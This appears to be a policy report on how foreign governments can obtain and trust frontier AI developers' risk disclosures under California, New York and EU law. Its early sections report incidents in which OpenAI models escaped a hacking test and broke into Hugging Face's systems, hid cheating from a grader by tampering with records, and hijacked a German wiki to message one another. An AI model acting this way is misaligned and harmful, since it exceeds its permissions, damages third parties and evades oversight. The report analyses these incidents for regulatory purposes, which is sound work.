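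In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) doesn't mention telling any government. Nor does it mention this in its technical report's account of its initial response, which describes work with outside security experts, a software supplier and Hugging Face. OpenAI also disclosed in the July statement that the models had used four accounts on four other services during the attack. It was notifying the services' owners but didn't name them publicly at the time, so a government couldn't tell whether one of them was in its country.

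Thailand's experience is probably typical. *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026), a July 31 bulletin from the country's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, repeated what OpenAI had published on its website three days earlier, including that the attack had affected more organisations than OpenAI first reported. Thai officials may have had other information, but everything in the bulletin was already public.

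### Whether OpenAI had to report it

SB 53 probably would not require a report of the attack. The attack caused no known death or injury, so it doesn't fall under the categories for weight theft and loss of control, even if "loss of control" describes what happened. The damage was also far below the threshold for a catastrophe.

The argument under the deception category is stronger. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the program that graded them, including by tampering with records. The test that led to the attack was designed to measure hacking ability, so the exception for tests meant to bring out deception might not apply. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", so it would find it awkward to deny that the models' behaviour showed a higher catastrophic risk.

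OpenAI could answer that fooling a grader isn't the same as subverting the company's controls, and that a model that breaks through a barrier hasn't deceived anyone. Scott Wiener's view that SB 53 didn't cover the attack also supports the narrower reading. The result would probably be the same under the RAISE Act's definition. If the attack had qualified under SB 53, OpenAI would have had until August 4 to tell Cal OES. If the RAISE Act had been in force and applied, its 72-hour deadline would have been July 23.

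The EU's definition fits much better. A break-in that gives an attacker administrator-level access to part of a company's production systems is plainly a serious cybersecurity breach, so the five-day deadline would have fallen on July 25. But it is unclear whether the duty covered these models.

Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before release and that the duty to report incidents also relates to market access. The model that caused most of the damage was an internal research model OpenAI never intended to release. On this reading, a company has less to report the more experimental its model is.

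But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* stresses that Sol was already on sale in Europe. According to OpenAI, agents running on Sol reproduced one of the exploits and copied some of Hugging Face's private evaluation data into a public dataset. For risk assessment, the Code's glossary generally treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. OpenAI would therefore have a weak defence if it said that it was testing a version of Sol with reduced safeguards, not the product that Europeans use.

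OpenAI therefore probably had to report the attack, but mainly because Sol was involved. If the internal model had acted alone, Küsters's argument would be much stronger, even though the victims would have been no better off. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the EU should update the AI Act to cover models still in testing.

### Did the EU learn of it from a blog post?

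Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from "a company blog post" and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported his remarks in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

Commission officials had given a different account on July 31, telling reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Anthropic had announced its models' break-ins on July 30.

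Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI connected its models to the attack on July 20 and published its blog post on July 21, so if it told the Commission first, it can't have done so much more than a day ahead. The Commission may not have told Parliament, in which case Benifei would have learned of the attack from the blog post. The officials didn't say when OpenAI contacted the Commission, or whether it did so in a formal incident report or a phone call.

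A formal report under the Code would have had to cover the victims and the chain of events, and be followed by regular updates and an analysis of the cause. The officials said only that the companies would send more information. There appears to be no public confirmation that OpenAI filed a formal report on the Hugging Face attack. In July, the AI Office couldn't yet fine a company for reporting late.

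### The German wiki

OpenAI did file an incident report with the Commission in another case. Its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI's monitoring or the AI Office, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed it on September 5, months after the events and weeks after its leadership learned of them.

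Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the report had arrived but wouldn't say when. Without the date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". It is also unclear which deadline applied, if any, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm. The template for incident reports that the Commission published in November 2025 doesn't settle which events a company has to report.

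Benifei told Euronews (*Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, 2026) that the AI Office should obtain access to models and run its own evaluations, and not "rely on corporate self-reporting". Independent tests might show that a model was prone to this kind of hijacking, but officials would still depend on the company, the victim or outside researchers to learn that one had happened.

OpenAI said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour and that the company was working with dozens of regulators around the world, PYMNTS reported. Some countries outside the EU and US may therefore already hear from OpenAI directly, though it can choose which ones and what to tell them. In September it promised to publish a framework for disclosing such incidents. Other governments could ask OpenAI to commit in that framework to notifying the authorities in any country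 where its models have broken into someone's systems, which the three laws do not require.

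## How far the published statements can be relied on

Other governments can't check most of what developers publish. How far they can trust it has to depend partly on what a company risks by publishing something false and on whether anyone independent has inspected the company.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. It also prohibits large frontier developers from misleading statements about whether they are following their own frameworks.

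California's ban on false statements should cover blog posts, interviews and letters to foreign ministries as well as the documents that companies must publish, because the law's text doesn't restrict the medium or the audience. Suppose the Indonesian government asked a company in San Francisco whether its new model had crossed the company's threshold for cyberattacks. The company could refuse to answer, but a false answer would probably break the law. A ministry may therefore learn more by asking one precise written question than by reading a vague paragraph in a system card.

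The ban is otherwise narrow. It concerns only catastrophic risk, so it wouldn't cover a false claim that a model refuses to write election propaganda. It also applies to statements, so a company that leaves out a bad test result breaks it only if the omission makes what it did publish misleading.

A company has a defence if its statement was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". For example, a company might write that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen, and a university might later show that it can. The company would probably have this defence if it had tested the model seriously, but probably not if it had hardly tested the model, even if it sincerely believed the claim.

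Legislators added this defence late. An analysis for the California Assembly lists it among amendments that also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The same amendments made risk assessments of internal models confidential. Developers would otherwise have had to publish them.

New York's RAISE Act will impose the same ban on false statements from January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has no general ban on misleading the public about a model's risks. The Commission can fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information, but this power does not cover statements on the company's website.

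### Fines and lawsuits

Under SB 53, California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for making a false statement, failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. The ban on false statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the law sets no fine for them.

New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the EU, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

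For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. If the same company made five false statements and a court counted each as a separate violation, it would face at most $5 million in California, slightly more than an hour's revenue, and $13 million in New York.

The fines in California and New York are too small to deter the largest companies. A lawsuit might deter them more, because the state's Attorney General could obtain internal emails and test results and use them in court. Customers, competitors and foreign governments could read whatever became public.

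In California, only the Attorney General can sue for these fines, and New York's law also gives private parties no right to sue. A foreign government can still send evidence to either state's Attorney General, much as the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. Investors may have another route because Anthropic is now a listed company, and American securities law lets people who bought shares sue over false statements that misled them. Those investors could include a state pension fund.

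Employees are more likely than foreign officials to know that a published claim is false. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and lets them sue a company that punishes them for reporting it. After the late amendments, outside testers on contract don't have this protection.

### Enforcement by late 2026

No authority appears to have fined a developer under any of the three laws by early December 2026. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and he served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the subpoena seeks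 more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

It isn't clear that the investigation is about SB 53. Pho reports that the state didn't think the attack met the law's threshold for reporting an incident. But the ban on misleading statements has no such threshold, so if OpenAI had told the public that its test environments were secure, Bonta could still ask whether that was misleading.

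Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August, after a group of states wrote to the company demanding transparency. Alabama isn't one of the three states the American Enterprise Institute lists as having frontier AI laws, so Marshall probably has to rely on more general laws. Duball also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

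Companies usually answer subpoenas in confidence, so other governments will probably learn little from these investigations unless one ends in a lawsuit or a published settlement. The same is true in Europe, where the AI Office has requested information but has not announced any fines.

### Changes that companies don't point out

A company's promise can be accurate when a ministry reads it, but the company can remove it within a year. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often companies tell readers about such changes.

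Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and the companies' own accounts of each revision. Seven developers had published more than one version. From these, Zhu took twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments across them.

A commitment here is any statement of what the company does or will do, whether it uses "must" or only "may". Zhu counted a change as material if it altered one of six things:

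- what the commitment covers
- the threshold or trigger
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- what the company discloses
- what happens after a given result

Adding a new commitment also counted as a material change. For each such change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn of it.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account doesn't identify. Some accounts name the area of a change but not its direction or substance. A strict version of the rate counts these changes as silent, and a lenient version doesn't.

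Suppose a company makes ten material changes. Its changelog describes four clearly, with entries such as "we raised our threshold for biological risk". It covers three more with "we revised our security commitments" and omits the other three.

- Strict rate: (3 + 3) ÷ 10 = 60%
- Lenient rate: 3 ÷ 10 = 30%

Unchanged commitments don't affect the rate, so it measures how openly a company revises its framework, not how much.

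The real figures are close to those in this example. Companies published an account for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They announced 140 clearly and 134 partly, and left out 118. The omission rate was therefore 64% on the strict count, which includes partly announced changes, and 30% on the lenient count, which excludes them.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
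|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 (April 2025) | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 27 | 48% | 11% |
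| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 24 | 71% | 25% |

The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of any of them.

Across all twelve revisions, 230 of 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments. With those included, these three kinds of change account for about 48% of all material changes. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened even if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those mixed cases, the share falls from 75% to 70%.

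Companies were vaguer about weakening their commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, they did not disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies apparently mention the areas they have weakened about as often as those they have strengthened, but are less likely to say which way the commitment changed.

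Some of the lost commitments would have mattered to other countries. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for its model releases. The next version has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and this change is not listed among the twelve items in the changelog. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI substantially speeding up AI development, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It later removed the figure and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

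Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It now promises to do so at least every twelve months, and in its changelog it attributes the change to "regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU Code both require a yearly review, so the laws may have given Microsoft a reason to hold these discussions less often.

A company can also replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them trivial. But in early 2025 Meta used such a replacement to narrow its framework, so that it no longer covered models that matched but did not surpass the most capable ones.

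xAI's latest revision raises a legal question. Between December 2025 and June 2026 the company made 44 material changes by Zhu's count. One of them removed a numerical limit on how often a model could be dishonest in a particular test. SB 53's 30-day rule already applied, but Zhu found no published justification for the changes. xAI may have published one elsewhere, or it may argue that the changes weren't material in the legal sense. Otherwise it may have broken the rule.

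The duty to justify changes hasn't obviously made companies clearer. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after, though eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. Zhu's explanation is that a justification tells readers why a framework changed without listing what changed. The study proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction.

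A marked-up copy shows readers every edit to a policy. When Anthropic updated its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes. The changelog and version history alone would have left two of them unclear.

### Anthropic's withdrawn versions

Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five revisions of that policy, but not for the largest one. The policy is voluntary, however, and Anthropic's record is worse for the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53.

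The changelog in that framework describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the website where it hosts the document. According to the changelog, the March version revised the tiers in all four risk categories, and the June version revised the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic gives reasons for the changes, such as reflecting the threat more accurately, but not the old numbers or wording. A reader with only the current version can't tell whether a threshold went up or down.

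This would matter in a dispute. If a model released in February had passed the thresholds of the time, an official in Nairobi would need the February text to know what passing them meant. The Attorney General could presumably obtain it from Anthropic, but the official would have to find someone who had saved a copy.

### How much the study can bear

Claude, Anthropic's own model, did the first round of classification and the repeat rounds that tested it. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and later re-examined every row where the repeat rounds differed. No other person classified the changes independently, and Zhu had written the classification rules.

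As a further check, two other Claude models classified a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu about which changes were material, but less about which ones the companies had announced. Agreement on announcements was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Even a tentative conclusion usually requires at least 0.667. Most of the disagreement was about whether an announcement was clear or only partial. On that sample, the two models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%.

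The lenient rate is less reliable than the strict rate. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, because many changes that first looked silent had been partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates also depend on how finely a framework is divided. If each section counts as one unit, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The safest conclusion is that companies do not clearly announce about half or more of their changes. Two of the eight accounts came from Anthropic and five from its American competitors (OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and, twice, Google DeepMind), so it would be useful to have people repeat the classification as a check on a Claude model's judgment. A university in any country could do this, because Zhu has published the data. The AI Office receives each update to the frameworks of companies that have signed the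 Code, so it could also calculate the share of changes that each of them does not clearly announce.

### Scores for frameworks and disclosure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall from 100% comes from things that no company was doing.

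The average disclosure score in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Neither study tests whether companies keep their promises, so a company could score well on both and still skip a test it had promised to run.

Scores also go out of date. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have all published new versions since the December evaluation. A ministry that relies on a score should check which version the score covers. The Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower logs edits to companies' policies, including unannounced ones.

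### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises SB 53 for its lack of verification and quotes Governor Newsom as admitting that the bill "does a little, not enough". Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which according to Morrison Foerster is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits start in 2028.

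An auditor could compare a company's records with its framework. If the company had promised to test each model before staff used it widely, the dates in its records would show whether it had. But a company that had promised only "appropriate" tests could pass easily, because such a vague promise gives an auditor little to check.

Other countries will benefit only from what reaches the public. A one-line opinion that a company had complied would add a little confidence, but a list of the promises it had broken would be far more useful. It is too early to tell which will be published.

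California is also moving towards outside checks. Governor Newsom had signed bills on chatbots and independent audits by mid-September, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Ziosi argues that the state still needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies.

Two companies have voluntarily given outsiders internal access. One of them, Anthropic, announced in October 2026 that it had given six staff members of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

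OpenAI announced similar agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay could matter a great deal to a hospital in Jakarta that was already using the model covered by the report.

These evaluators may help other countries more than the confidential filings do, because they can publish what they find. But the companies can end the arrangements. A company could make its promise firmer by writing it into its SB 53 framework.

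The necessary expertise is also rare, and the people who have it move between the companies and the bodies that oversee them. One contributor to the study that Ziosi worked on has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third Cal OES. A ministry should check who paid an evaluator and where its staff worked before, although these moves don't make the contributors' work unreliable.

### Whether the American laws will last

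SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, and the federal government has tried several times to override state AI laws. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* recounts that Congress rejected an early proposal to ban state regulation. Attorney General Bonta joined 36 attorneys general in opposing a similar provision in a defence bill, and then opposed a Federal Communications Commission inquiry into preempting state AI laws.

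In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress override state laws that impose "undue burdens". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argued that states shouldn't regulate AI development at all because it crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general fraud and consumer protection laws.

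Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the override could cover all three states' laws on frontier developers. The draft would also create federal requirements for frontier models, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains.

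In July, the two representatives and four colleagues introduced part of that plan as the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules for developing and deploying frontier models (Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). By September, senators were negotiating a tougher draft. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), it would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

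None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. Duball reports that companies have begun adopting a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump laid out.

A federal law could leave other countries better informed if it required companies throughout the United States to publish at least as much as California requires. They would be worse off if it overrode state laws and imposed weaker duties. Companies might keep publishing frameworks and system cards, but they could stop whenever they wanted. State attorneys general could still use general fraud laws against a company that lied to its customers, but those laws wouldn't require it to publish anything. The EU's rules would still apply, but they require public summaries only where "necessary".

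Even a temporary override could do lasting damage to the public record. If Congress passed an override in early 2027 that lasted until early 2030, the first Illinois audits might not take place in 2028.

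## How confidential information could reach another government

A government that doesn't want to rely on published statements could try to get the confidential files. The AI Office, Cal OES and the DFS office have different rules about sharing what they receive. The developer has copies of everything it filed and could show them to a foreign government itself.

### Article 78 of the AI Act

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the AI Act to keep what they learn confidential. This covers intellectual property and trade secrets, according to Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*. The European Commission's *Recital 167* adds national security and the integrity of legal proceedings, among other interests. The AI Office might therefore refuse to show Kenya a company's Model Report because it was investigating the company, even if the company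 was happy to share the report.

Paragraph 5 makes an exception that lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators with which they have concluded "bilateral or multilateral confidentiality arrangements guaranteeing an adequate level of ..." (as reproduced in Mishcon's *Article 78*). The exchange must also be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements. This text is still current, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends no article between 77 and 95.

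If Indonesia wanted the Model Report on a model that its banks use, it would need a body that counts as a regulatory authority. A ministry with no powers over AI companies might not qualify. The body would have to negotiate an arrangement with the Commission and show that it could keep the report secret, even from Indonesians who requested it under their country's freedom of information law. It could then request the report and explain why it needed it. The Commission could still refuse, because paragraph 5 allows but doesn't require exchanges.

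It is unclear whether any existing arrangement covers general-purpose models. In November 2024, the Commission signed an AI safety arrangement with Singapore that provides for exchanging information and testing models together, but it may not include the confidentiality guarantee that Article 78 requires. Other governments could ask the Commission for a list of its arrangements, which it would have little reason to keep secret.

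Member states can also use paragraph 5. They don't normally receive Model Reports, but some incident reports go to national authorities as well as to the AI Office. If a model caused harm in both France and Senegal, a French authority with a copy of the incident report might be able to share it with Senegal under an arrangement between the two countries.

In an emergency, paragraph 4 could be more useful. Under it, the confidentiality duty doesn't affect authorities' rights and obligations to exchange information and spread warnings, including in "cross-border cooperation". The AI Office could argue that this lets it warn Indonesia about a model that was breaking into hospital computers, without handing over the incident report. But the paragraph only preserves rights that authorities already have, and it doesn't oblige the AI Office to warn anyone. "Cross-border cooperation" may also have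 been meant to cover only cooperation between member states.

The 2026 amendments also limit how the AI Office may use some information. When the same company makes a model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office is now usually the only body that supervises the product under the AI Act. It may use information it collects with its new powers over these products only for the purpose of the Act, so a Kenyan regulator that wanted the information for a case under Kenyan consumer law might not get it. However, the AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds that such a product breaks the Act or when it makes a company's promises binding, and other governments will be able to read the main content of those decisions without any arrangement.

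### Cal OES and the DFS office

SB 53 doesn't mention sharing with foreign governments. The text published by Counsel Stack lets Cal OES and the Attorney General send incident and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". This permission doesn't cover the summaries on internal models, so it is doubtful that Cal OES could share those even with the federal government.

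Cal OES is unlikely to send a report to anyone outside SB 53's list of recipients, because it has to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before sending one even to a recipient on the list. A foreign ministry could argue that the list is only a set of examples, since SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid sending reports to anyone else, but courts often read such lists as complete.

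New York's rule is much broader. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lets the DFS office send incident reports and summaries about internal models to "other governmental entities".

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the agency may pass on | Incident reports and whistleblowers' reports | Incident reports and summaries on internal models |
| Who may receive it | The Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies | "Other governmental entities" |
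| Risks to trade secrets and security | The agency must strongly consider them | The office may consider them |

As with disclosure statements, it's unclear whether a foreign regulator counts as a "governmental entity", because the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) doesn't define "governmental entities". New York's drafters copied much of SB 53 but replaced its list of recipients with this broader phrase, which suggests that they wanted to give the office more freedom. They also wrote "federal" elsewhere in the same section when they meant only the federal government.

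On the other hand, the section says that New York's Freedom of Information Law does not apply to any report the office passes on. That exemption protects a report held by another New York agency but would not protect one held by a ministry in Jakarta, so the drafters were probably thinking of American recipients. The federal government might also object to a state sending sensitive security information abroad.

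The office could settle the question with a regulation that defines the phrase to include foreign regulators if they promise confidentiality. DFS already licenses the New York branches of foreign banks, so it has experience dealing with regulators abroad. Ziosi expects many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. New York's law lets the office consider an incident's severity and any continuing risk when deciding whether to share a report, so an attack on Indonesian hospitals would be a strong case for sharing. But the office, like Cal OES, might not know where the harm happened.

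### Through the US federal government

Cal OES could send an incident report to a federal agency, which could then pass it to the country where the harm occurred. Both agencies would have to decide to share it, and the affected country might not know there was a report to ask for. The federal agency would also need legal authority to share any trade secrets in the report, because it is a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without authority.

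The federal government also collects information. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on classified tests.

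The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers, but it doesn't mention foreign governments or explain who can be a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the lack of public criteria, without which a hospital in Nairobi can't tell whether it could qualify. The order presents early access as a way to protect critical infrastructure, but it does so as part of an "America First" approach to cybersecurity.

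Foreign officials are unlikely to get these assessments through the US Freedom of Information Act. The Act prohibits intelligence agencies, including the NSA, from releasing records in response to requests from foreign governments. Other agencies can answer such requests but can withhold classified records and confidential commercial information.

The US government has also become less open with the public. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, has stopped publishing its research, and its staff report to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Close intelligence partners such as the United Kingdom and Australia may still receive some results privately, but Kenya and Indonesia are probably less likely to.

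### The network of AI safety institutes

Several governments have institutes that test AI models, and in November 2024 they formed an international network. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute, UK AISI, lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Indonesia, India, Brazil and Nigeria are not members.

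*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) reports that members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised at their first meeting to share research, results of their own tests, ways of interpreting results and technical tools "as appropriate". Members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name accompanies a focus on how to measure and evaluate AI, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

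Much of what the network produces is public, so non-member countries can use it too. In July 2026 it published its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). The guide explains how to choose existing tests that a computer can score, how to draw out a model's abilities and how to record the results. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results, test safeguards or study how much a model helps people compared with, say, an internet search. An official in Jakarta could use it to test a model's knowledge of virology, but not to decide whether the score meant the model was dangerous.

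Members also test models together. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes an exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. An earlier exercise tested safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili, a test that none of the three laws requires of developers. These exercises are mainly meant to improve testing methods, so they may not cover the model that a Kenyan hospital wants to buy.

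What members share privately is much less clear. Thurnherr, a researcher at King's College London, proposed rules for the British and American institutes, which have the best access to the leading companies. Under these rules, the institutes would sort information by whether it contains company secrets and how much damage a leak could do.

| Thurnherr's advice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share with the network | Standards and software for testing, standards for managing risk, definitions of an incident, lessons from running an institute |
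| Decide case by case | Test results once a model is on sale, detailed test methods, forecasts of what future models will be able to do |
| Don't share with the network for now | Test results and access to a model before its release, reports on cyberattacks against AI companies, proprietary information |

Most of the test results in a Model Report would be in the middle group, at least after the model's release. A detailed report on a theft of model weights would be in the last group. Thurnherr suggests that institutes might still share this kind of information with trusted allies, which could leave Kenya out even though it belongs to the network.

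In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share*, Canada's institute also advises evaluators to withhold anything that could enable misuse or spoil a test. But it wants them to report which version or configuration of a model they tested, how they tested it and how uncertain the results are. If institutes followed this advice, other governments could at least tell whether a result applied to the version on sale in their country.

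Article 78 still applies between members of the network, so the AI Office couldn't give Kenya a Model Report just because Kenya and the EU are both members. But Article 78 allows multilateral arrangements, so the members could negotiate one together and later open it to countries such as Indonesia. A single arrangement would be less work for a small regulator than separate talks with the EU, the UK and Japan.

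Two governments can also cooperate directly. Canada and the UK have agreed to share expertise and computing resources and to exchange staff, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. An Indonesian official who spent a year at the British institute would probably have to keep companies' secrets, but could return home much better able to judge which test results are worrying.

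### Asking the developer

A government can also ask the developer directly for documents. None of the three laws generally forbids a company from showing its Model Report, or the summaries it sent to California, to a foreign government. The company might have to remove classified information or get permission from an outside evaluator, but it wouldn't need to wait for the Commission to sign an arrangement.

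A government has the most influence before it buys. If Kenya's health ministry wanted a chatbot for its hospitals, it could make the contract depend on seeing the relevant test results under a confidentiality agreement. It could also require the company to report serious incidents within, say, three days, and to provide new results before changing the model. It should get these promises from the developer itself, because a local reseller may never have seen the Model Report.

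The health ministry would do better to ask a few precise questions than to demand every document. According to UK AISI, France's institute recommends that evaluators with few resources start from the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it. The ministry might ask how often the model gave dangerous medical advice in Swahili, and decide in advance what rate would be too high.

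A company can refuse a government's contract terms, and losing one hospital contract in Nairobi would cost OpenAI or Google very little. Several governments would have more influence if they bought together, but they would have to agree on what to ask for. A contract also covers only what the government buys, so officials would learn nothing from it about a model that most Kenyans use on their phones, or about one that a university downloads for free.

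A government could instead pass a law that applies to every company selling in the country, as South Korea did with its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. Developers of AI systems above a computing threshold, which a decree sets at 10^26 operations, must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They must also have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and must submit the results of this work to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

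The Act applies to foreign companies whose activities affect the South Korean market or users. Those above a certain size with no office in the country must appoint a local representative, who is responsible for submitting these results. The ministry can therefore get information on an American model directly from the developer. It can also investigate suspected violations and order a company to correct them.

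South Korea may still learn less than the AI Office does. The Act describes the contents of a filing in much less detail than the Code does for a Model Report. The maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000, would be too small to matter much to OpenAI or Google, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The companies have better reasons to comply, since South Korea is a valuable market and the ministry could publicize a refusal.

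If a smaller country copied the Act, companies might withhold their best models instead of filing. Developers have already delayed models in the EU, a far larger market. The smaller country could reduce that risk by accepting documents that companies have already written. If Kenya required every developer with a Model Report to submit the same report there, complying would take little extra work. Companies without a Model Report could submit their California summaries and system cards.

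Trade agreements may limit what such a law can require. Members of the CPTPP, a trade pact that includes Malaysia, Vietnam and Chile, generally can't require foreign companies to hand over the source code of mass-market software as a condition of selling it. A law that required only test results would probably be allowed, because test results aren't source code.

### What regulators do with medicines

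Medicines regulators have exchanged companies' secrets for decades. A drug company gives a regulator unpublished trial results and manufacturing details that would hurt the company if a competitor saw them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can still share confidential commercial information with a foreign regulator that does similar work.

The foreign regulator must first state in writing that it has the legal authority to keep the information from the public. It must also promise not to disclose the information unless the company gives written permission or the FDA confirms that it is no longer confidential. The FDA can then share the information if the company agrees or, even without the company's agreement, if sharing would serve public health.

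An agreement on AI could use the same conditions, with a few additions:

- **Documents and purpose.** A health ministry might need test results and a description of the safeguards, but not the model's architecture. It would promise to use them only to decide whether and how to use the model.
- **Power to keep them secret.** The country's freedom of information law would have to exempt the documents, and the regulator would have to show that it does.
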